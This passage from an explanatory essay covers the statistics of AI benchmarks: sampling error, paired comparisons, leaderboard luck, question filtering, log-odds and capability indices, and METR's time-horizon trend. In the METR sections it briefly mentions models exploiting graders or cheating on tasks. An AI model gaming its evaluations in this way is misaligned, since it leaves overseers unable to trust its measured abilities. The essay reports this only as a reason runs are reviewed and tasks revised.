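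This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the company had instead written five questions about each of ten timetable pages, a model that misread a page would tend to get several of the questions about it wrong. Five questions about one page therefore provide less information than five questions about different pages. The correction is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Here m is 5, so if ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 50 tasks then count as about 17, and the interval widens to about 19 points either way.

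The correction can be just as large for real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its standard error was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages, so the questions are worth about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of AI agents that program games, share 11 game scenes, but the average correlation within a scene was zero. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation in their own results.

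Even when tasks are independent, the usual formula makes intervals too narrow if the test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with 100 questions each and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the model might still fail about one task in six.

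Many benchmark scores come without a confidence interval. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, whose makers reported scores without one, and notes that such tests are expensive to run. Readers can still estimate a rough interval from the score and the number of tasks.

### Why reruns don't replace new tasks

A score varies for two reasons. The model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and the test may happen to contain unusually easy or hard questions. Running the model again on the same questions averages out only the first kind of variation.

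Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly across questions, from 0% to 100%. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from the model's inconsistency between runs and one-third from the choice of questions, so reruns can remove at most two-thirds. With 50 tasks, the interval is about 14 points either way after one run, and reruns can't bring it below 8. If the company can pay for 200 runs, running 50 tasks four times each gives an interval of about 10 points either way, while running 200 different tasks once each gives about 7.

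A common mistake is to count every run as a new task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 100 times, whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Treating the 2,000 results as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the real margin is about 13 points because there are only 20 tasks.

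The choice of tasks doesn't matter if people care about those particular tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of an important open problem. Nobody would dismiss a solution as a sample of one, because the chance of success beforehand was close to zero. Wang suspects that similar reasoning makes people comfortable with very small benchmarks of hard agent tasks. But that reasoning doesn't apply to these benchmarks, because once models succeed on some of the tasks, comparing their scores requires the usual statistics.

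### Comparing models task by task

Suppose one model gets 150 of the railway company's 200 tasks right and a later one gets 160. Calculated from the totals alone, the margin of error on this difference of 5 percentage points is about 8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Comparing the models' results task by task is more informative. Suppose the models had the same result on 180 tasks, while the later model alone solved 15 of the others and the earlier model alone solved 5. The interval for the five-point difference shrinks to about 4 points either way, so it excludes zero. METR used this method, called a paired comparison, to compare its two evaluation systems. Luck in the choice of questions largely cancels out because both models attempt the same ones. The models would have to disagree on many more tasks for the same gap to be plausibly due to chance.

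Wang shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For two models that score around 50%, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if testers compare only totals. With a paired comparison, 8 points are enough. If testers also average over many runs, they can detect differences of 2 to 4 points. Reruns are therefore useful for comparing two models on the same test, but they can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

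Paired comparisons require results for each task, which many developers don't publish. Statistics based only on totals, including the saturation index, can therefore make models look harder to tell apart than they are.

The number of tasks needed also depends on how close the models are. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed tests to find out how much of a benchmark must be run to show reliably which of two systems would come out ahead. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, and 90% in SWE-bench Verified. Huang allowed up to a quarter of comparisons to remain undecided, so these figures don't mean that every pair could be separated.

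### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The highest score on a long leaderboard is usually a little too high, because a system is more likely to come first if it was lucky with the tasks. Suppose 100 teams submit equally good systems one after another. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. On average, the record will be broken about four times even though the systems aren't getting better.

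Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly drew small samples of a benchmark's tasks and measured how far the score of each sample's top-scoring system exceeded that system's score on the full test. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test. On the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which listed 173 systems, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

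The order at the top was also uncertain. Two systems shared first place, but each came first in only about 30% of the samples, and the third-place system did in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was between 0.1 and 3.9 points too high.

Keeping the tasks private doesn't remove this kind of luck, and developers who publish only the best of many variants add to it. It matters much less for a long-term trend, though. If the best systems of January and December both benefit from about a point of luck, the measured rise between them is still correct. Luck is a good reason to distrust a record set by half a point, but it can't explain a rise of 40 points.

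### Questions chosen because models fail them

Makers of hard benchmarks often test candidate questions on current models and discard those the models can answer. This keeps the test from being too easy at release, but it also distorts the early trend.

Suppose the railway company has 1,000 candidate questions. Its current model always fails 400 of them and gets each of the other 600 right half the time, so its true score is 30%. The company runs the model once and removes the 300 or so questions it answers correctly. The model's score on the remaining 700 or so is zero, because it has just failed all of them. If the company runs the model on them again, it will get about half of the 300 remaining answerable questions right and score about 21%, although the model has not changed.

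Now suppose a new model's success rate is 25 points higher on both kinds of question, so it scores 55% on the full 1,000 questions and 46% on the filtered 700. Anyone who starts the trend at zero will see a rise of 46 points on the filtered questions, when the real improvement is 25.

Humanity's Last Exam went through such a filter. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for it, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Each question was first tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Questions without images were also tested on two other OpenAI models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model answered it correctly.

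On the finished exam, the four models used to filter every question scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to the models' inconsistency and call the low scores "partially by design". They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The best early score was o3-mini's 13.4% on the questions without images, where o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that lead may exist only because o1 was used to filter the questions and o3-mini was not.

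The filter makes the starting point look worse than it was, because the exam leaves out the expert questions that models could already answer in 2024. It can't explain the later rise to 44.7% in April 2026, since rerunning the old models would not have produced anything close to that score. Filtering also doesn't guarantee a rapid rise. Phan and colleagues thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the top score was still below that four months later.

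Other well-known tests were built with similar filters. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) reports that MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and that BigCodeBench-Hard, a programming test, includes only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. TruthfulQA's developers discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 got right, then wrote more questions without this filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions.

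Li measured how much being on such a panel lowers a model's score. On the MMLU questions that were kept, five of MMLU-Pro's eight panel models scored on average 1.7 points lower than similar models that had not been on the panel. The differences ranged from a loss of more than five points for one Llama 2 model to a gain of one point for Yi-6B. In simulations with MMLU questions and the same rule, the average loss was 6.5 points with a panel of eight and about one point with a panel of 64, since a single model has less influence on a larger panel.

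A filter can also hide progress. Li found that 31 models that scored below 40% on the full set of MMLU questions all scored between 24% and 27% on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, about what guessing would give (25%). The differences between these weaker models almost disappeared, so a trend that included them would have looked flat before it rose. For models clearly above the guessing level, the filter changed the ranking no more than a random choice of questions would have.

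Filters let wrong answer keys through and also tend to keep questions whose answers people dispute, according to *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021).

### Correcting for the filter

The simplest correction is to run the filtering models again on the finished test and start the trend from those scores. In the railway example, the trend would start at 21% instead of zero, and the rise to 46% would match the real improvement of 25 points. Phan and colleagues published such scores for Humanity's Last Exam. This correction works only while the old models can still be run, and the GPT-3 version that filtered TruthfulQA is no longer available.

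Benchmark makers can do better by keeping a random sample of the questions they reject. If the railway company tested both models on its 300 rejected questions, it could recover their scores of 30% and 55% on the full set. Li also recommends that makers name the models on the panel and publish the filtering rule and the results for each question. Anyone comparing models, Li adds, should report results for the panel's models separately. When none of this information is available, it is safer to measure the trend only among models that were not used in the filtering.

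Some researchers would rather avoid collecting questions that current models fail. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that this method is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Models can fail a question because it is ambiguous or obscure, and test makers can write a hard test without such a filter by choosing a hard subject.

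### Which tests people build and report

The choice of benchmarks can bias the overall picture even if every test is fair. A lead author on METR's study of task lengths writes that the group, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. This is sensible, since a test that every model fails for ten years can't rank them, but it means that designers tend to build tests where they expect progress.

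Suppose AI is improving quickly at 50 kinds of work and hardly at all at another 50. If designers, without meaning to mislead anyone, build tests for 40 of the first 50 and only five of the others, 40 of the 45 benchmarks (89%) will show rapid progress, although AI is improving quickly at only half the kinds of work.

Developers then choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tests a new model on 20 benchmarks, the model is no better than the last one, and each measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. If the company reports only the five best results, they will show an average gain of about 3.6 points. The largest gains that developers report are too big for chance alone to explain. It is harder to rule out that they reflect real but uneven progress, because a company could report a 30-point gain in programming and leave out a test of something else on which its model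 didn't improve.

Studies can also miss published tests whose results are out of date or too few. The saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues had to leave out BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, because its leaderboard was out of date. Ott and colleagues had enough results to classify the curves of fewer than a fifth of their benchmarks.

It isn't clear which way leaving out abandoned benchmarks biases the results. People may abandon a benchmark because models have solved it, because models keep failing it, or because it was never much good. Leaving out the solved ones makes saturation look rarer than it is, and leaving out the ones that models keep failing makes it look more common. To measure the bias, researchers could run current models on every benchmark published in a given year, including those that nobody uses any more.

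### Tests fixed long in advance

Large gains also appear on tests that their makers fixed long before the models existed, which is the best reply to worries about selection. MMLU's questions date from 2020, and the best score has risen from 48.9% to over 90%. Because the test has nearly 16,000 questions, sampling error is less than a point either way. Its makers also did not filter out questions that models could already answer, which would have lowered the first scores.

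MMLU shows that scores can rise a lot even when the sample is large and the questions aren't filtered. This evidence is not conclusive, because the questions have been public for years and some have probably leaked into training data. MMLU is also not a random pick from the tests of 2020, since it is famous partly because models improved on it.

Famous open problems in mathematics are a stronger example. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so nobody chose it with language models in mind, and there was no answer to leak. djbinder's list of 100 open problems, 32 of which were solved within six months, still has a selection effect, but one that puts people at a disadvantage. A problem is open only if every mathematician who tried it has failed, so the human score is zero by construction when the list is made, as it was for the railway company's model on its filtered questions. The list is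 therefore good evidence that AI has improved, but not of how AI compares with mathematicians across all the problems they work on, including those they solve within a week.

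## Choosing a scale on which to measure speed

We can know that AI has improved without knowing how fast. Speed is distance divided by time, and the distance between two benchmark scores depends on the units used to measure it.

### Points and log-odds

If one model goes from 2% to 10% on the railway test and another goes from 50% to 84.5%, the first gains 8 percentage points and the second gains 34.5. But they gain the same amount by another common measure, the proportional increase in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The first model's odds rise from 2:98 to 10:90 and the second's rise from 1:1 to about 5.4:1, so both increase about 5.4-fold.

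The log-odds of a score p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds, so both models gain about 1.7 units. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The scale has no top or bottom, so a small gain in points near 0% or 100% is a large gain in log-odds.

Switching scales can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. If the best model scores 50%, 70% and 86% in three successive years, it gains 20 percentage points and then 16. In log-odds, it gains 0.85 and then 0.97.

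MMLU shows the same effect. The best score rose by 18.7 points from UnifiedQA to Chinchilla, about five times the 3.8-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. After adjusting for guessing (25%) and a ceiling of 93%, the two gains are nearly equal, at 1.13 and 0.92 units of log-odds. But the second figure depends heavily on the ceiling, and would be 1.81 with a ceiling of 91% or 0.64 with a ceiling of 95%. Log-odds correct for the crowding of scores near the ceiling, but they also magnify any error in estimating it.

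### Which claims need which scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 10° to 20° is the same amount of warming as going from 20° to 30°. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as kilograms do, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as heavy as another.

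An ordinal scale is enough to claim that this year's models are better than last year's. Saying that progress is faster, slower or accelerating means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale. Claims that a model is "twice as capable", or that capability is growing exponentially, require a ratio scale.

Some claims about pace require only that scores can be ranked, because they compare how long it took to cover the same range of scores. If one developer's models took 20 months to go from 60% to 80% on a test and another's took ten, the second developer was faster over that range, however large an improvement it represents. But this comparison doesn't show whether going from 80% to 90% is a larger or smaller improvement than going from 60% to 80%.

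### Why some tests saturate faster

Even when ability grows steadily, how quickly a test saturates depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's ability grows by 4.4 units of log-odds a year, and a task one unit harder lowers its log-odds of success by one. On a test of equally hard tasks, the score goes from 10% to 90% in one year, because those scores are 4.4 units apart. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly over 20 units, the same increase takes about 3.7 years.

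Someone who watched only the first test would see almost no progress, then a jump, then a plateau, and might report a breakthrough followed by a stall. A series of such tests, each slightly harder than the last, would show one jump after another. Test makers can cause this unintentionally by discarding questions that current models can answer, which removes the easy end of the difficulty range.

### The debate over emergent abilities

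Scoring rules can also make steady progress look sudden. This was the main issue in a 2022–2023 dispute about what happens as language models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, GPT-3 models did almost no arithmetic correctly until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when accuracy rose sharply. If new abilities really arrive this way, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

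Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% per digit it scores 35%, at 95% it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, the sudden jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

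The reply explains many of the jumps, but all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The jump is then real for users, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Later work also found jumps that scoring doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

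The arithmetic in the ten-digit example also applies to AI agents. If every step of a long job must succeed, small gains in reliability per step produce large gains in the chance of completing the job. A test of long jobs can therefore separate models more sharply than a test of single steps.

### One scale from many tests

A single test covers too narrow a range of ability to show several years of progress, so researchers have tried to combine tests. Exam designers had a similar problem, because a pupil's mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the exam's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed item response theory to separate the two.

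Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI. They treated each benchmark as a single item and assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The log-odds of the score are α_b(C_m − D_b), so each extra unit of capability adds the same amount, α_b, to the log-odds. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty.

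Benchmarks can share one scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose that the old railway test and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model A took only the old test, model C took only the new one, and both scored 50%. Model B took both tests, scoring 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one. Model B is therefore 2.2 units above the old test and 2.2 below the new one, so the new test is 4.4 units harder. This makes model C 4.4 units more capable than model A, although they have no test in common.

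In practice, the slopes are also unknown, so the calculation needs many models scored on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer search to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The search did not use release dates, so the steady rise in capability they found over time was not built into the method.

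Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks in the version described in its *Overview*. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The original paper put GPT-5 at 2.65, while the index now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It would therefore be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a real example of how much slopes matter. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the recent pace of the best models, that gain takes two and a half years on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

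Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 92.5% in fourteen months. If that test had a slope of about 0.37, compared with 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the whole rise would be consistent with an unchanged pace of 14 points a year. Tuning models for such puzzles could also have contributed to the rise.

### A single ability, and how uncertain it is

The equation gives each model one number, as if a single ability decided every score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and chose it for simplicity. The equation still works fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that requires images.

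The gaps between a model's scores in different subjects can be large compared with a year's progress. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but was ahead of Astra in software engineering. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the overall ranking. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without changing the questions.

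Uncertainty comes mainly from missing and uninformative scores. A score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of a model's capability, because models with a wide range of abilities would get it. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It now fits the equation with Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for a model instead of a single best guess. In its September data, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, while the interval for LLaMA-7B, a weak model from 2023, ran from 85.6 to 103.4. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is fixed.

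These intervals assume the equation is right, so the true uncertainty is greater. Scores also change when new data are added. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's article.

### How fast the index has risen

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning had been rising by 6 points a year.

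The record has since reached 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The trend line was at about 168 that week, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it. But the 90% prediction range for a new record was about 164 to 174, so the score is still consistent with a steady trend, though at the upper edge. More records this far above the trend would be better evidence of a faster pace.

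The size and date of the earlier acceleration depend on how researchers fit the lines. Epoch AI previously estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward, which places the change several months before the first reasoning model. Ho and colleagues found a similar break, with a 1.95-fold increase in speed. When they tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

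### Lewis's argument against the y-axis

The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that none of these scales can show how fast AI capability is growing, because capability has "no good y-axis". His first premise, that claims about speed need an interval scale, was set out above and is hard to dispute.

The second premise is that a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of what people care about. A score on a mathematics test is evidence of how well someone answers such questions, which is in turn evidence of how good they are at mathematics. Such evidence is usually good enough to rank people, but not to measure how far apart they are. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better. The value of a gain also depends on the job. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of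 its attempts could change the world, while an autopilot that succeeds 90% of the time is useless.

Third, Lewis argues that item response theory doesn't recover the missing distances, because the distances it produces come from the curve that researchers assume. The S-shaped curve in the equation above makes equal steps on the scale correspond to equal steps in log-odds. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would make them correspond to equal steps in percentage points, and it fits the benchmark data about as well. Lewis concedes that this choice hardly changes the overall picture. The more serious problem is the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, because without it the data determine only an order.

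The fourth premise is that test makers adapt their benchmarks to the models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the newer ones also test mathematics, coding and long reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The new tests may therefore have stretched the scale around when progress seemed to speed up. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes may have changed while the equation still measured capability correctly.

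Finally, even a perfect interval scale for answering benchmark questions would not measure general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these models, the top two on the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

Epoch AI takes a different view in its FAQ on the index. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Lewis points out that the original paper estimated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, while many users had felt the opposite. Ho and colleagues suggested that frequent releases had made the later step less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the estimate of the earlier one. Lewis sees no reason to expect the index to match users' impressions.

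The argument is strongest against precise claims, such as a 2.3-fold acceleration. The two periods could be equally fast only if a point gained by the newer models represented less than half as much ability as a point gained by the older ones. That would be a large distortion, but nobody has an independent measure that rules it out. Rough comparisons are safer, and Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one.

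Stretching the scale doesn't affect claims about order. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to match GPT-5's score was GLM-5.1, in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. That lag is the same on any stretched version of the scale, although uncertainty in the two scores could shift it by some months.

### Anchoring the scale to time or money

One way to give the units meaning is to tie them to something outside the tests. METR does this by measuring time horizons in human working time. Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon has doubled.

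It's less clear that ability doubles when the time horizon does. In the figures Lewis uses, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case a steady rise in ability would produce an exponential rise in time horizons.

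Counting doublings instead of minutes avoids the absurd comparison, but some doublings may still be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant pace would get through the first stretch quickly and then appear to slow down.

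Lewis regards money as the least bad anchor. What customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, and a doubling of unemployment would matter even to people who know nothing about benchmarks. But economic figures also reflect prices, subsidies and how quickly firms reorganise their work. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to detect. Money is a sensible scale for an investor, but a regulator who wants to know what a model can do before its release can't wait for the economic data.

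### Agreement among scales

If scales built in different ways show the same change, the change is less likely to come from one scale's assumptions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones, but the WeirdML index did not.

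Ho and colleagues also found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. This is good evidence that the two scales rank models similarly, but weaker evidence that either scale correctly measures the distances between models, because both could be distorted in the same way.

Lewis thinks they are. METR's tasks also range from short single steps to long jobs, which separate models more sharply, and the best models reached the long jobs at about the time of the apparent acceleration. On this account, WeirdML showed no change because it was one test throughout. Epoch AI offers other explanations. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that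 sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because computers can check answers automatically.

Researchers could help decide between these accounts by fixing in advance a large set of tasks with widely spread difficulties, then running the best models of each year since 2023 on all of them with the same harness. If the later models still improved faster, a change in the tests could not be the reason.

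## The time-horizon trend and the tasks behind it

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known attempt to measure AI progress in a real unit. It shows how long people need for the tasks that each leading model completes 50% of the time, plotted against the model's release date. When METR published the chart in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Transistors can be counted directly, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, which people can criticise and improve.

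### From timed tasks to a trend line

The January 2026 version of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. The suite consists of 66 very short tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning problems from the RE-Bench collection.

METR measures a task's length by paying specialists to do it and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions as the model, and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, rather than the ordinary average of 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

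Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff review suspicious runs in case the model exploited the grading. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

logit p(t) = α − β·log2(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and logit p(t) is the log-odds of success. The log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. For a given β, a higher α means a stronger model.

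Suppose a model has a β of 0.6 and a 50% time horizon of two hours. The log-odds are zero at 50%, so α is 0.6 × log2(120), or about 4.14. At 80%, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving 1.39 = 4.14 − 0.6·log2(t), with t in minutes, gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts a success rate of 65% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. If β were 1 with the same 50% horizon, success would fall faster beyond two hours, but the 80% horizon would be longer, at about 46 minutes.

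The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the horizon grows from 30 minutes to four hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

People often misread the result. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original study, stresses in a note for METR that a time horizon isn't how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Testers also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

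The people METR timed also started each task without any background on it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who already knows the code. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long experts would need in their own jobs.

### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks. METR also removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. The table compares the new version with the original.

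| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The measured pace rose considerably over the period for which METR had new results. METR had re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones. The estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

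Those two models came out about 21 months apart. On the old figures, GPT-5's horizon is 16 times as long as that GPT-4 version's, which is four doublings, or one about every five months. On the new figures, although neither model had changed, it is 59 times as long, which is nearly six doublings, or one about every three and a half months.

METR had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks, and it suspects that they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so show a slightly different trend. The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones.

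With the larger set, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it may also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

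### Why precision fails near the ceiling

The improvement didn't last, because the models soon became too capable for the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range.

METR computes these intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly redraws the families of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts, and estimates the horizon again each time. A model as strong as Opus 4.6 fails few of the tasks. If a draw leaves out most of the tasks it fails, little data remains to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. That's why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

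When the data constrain the curve so little, small choices in the analysis matter. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the available tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and their horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short, so the trend had been slightly too steep. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6 dropped from about fourteen and a half hours to twelve.

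In a later research note, METR looked for other choices that could change the results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and in one test METR counted all those failures as successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The original curve had to be shallow to fit the failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply.

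The note also compares about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. One useful test of a method is to leave out a family of related tasks, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the missing results. A simple version in which all models have the same slope did best on this test, so estimating a separate slope, β, for each model seems to add more noise than information.

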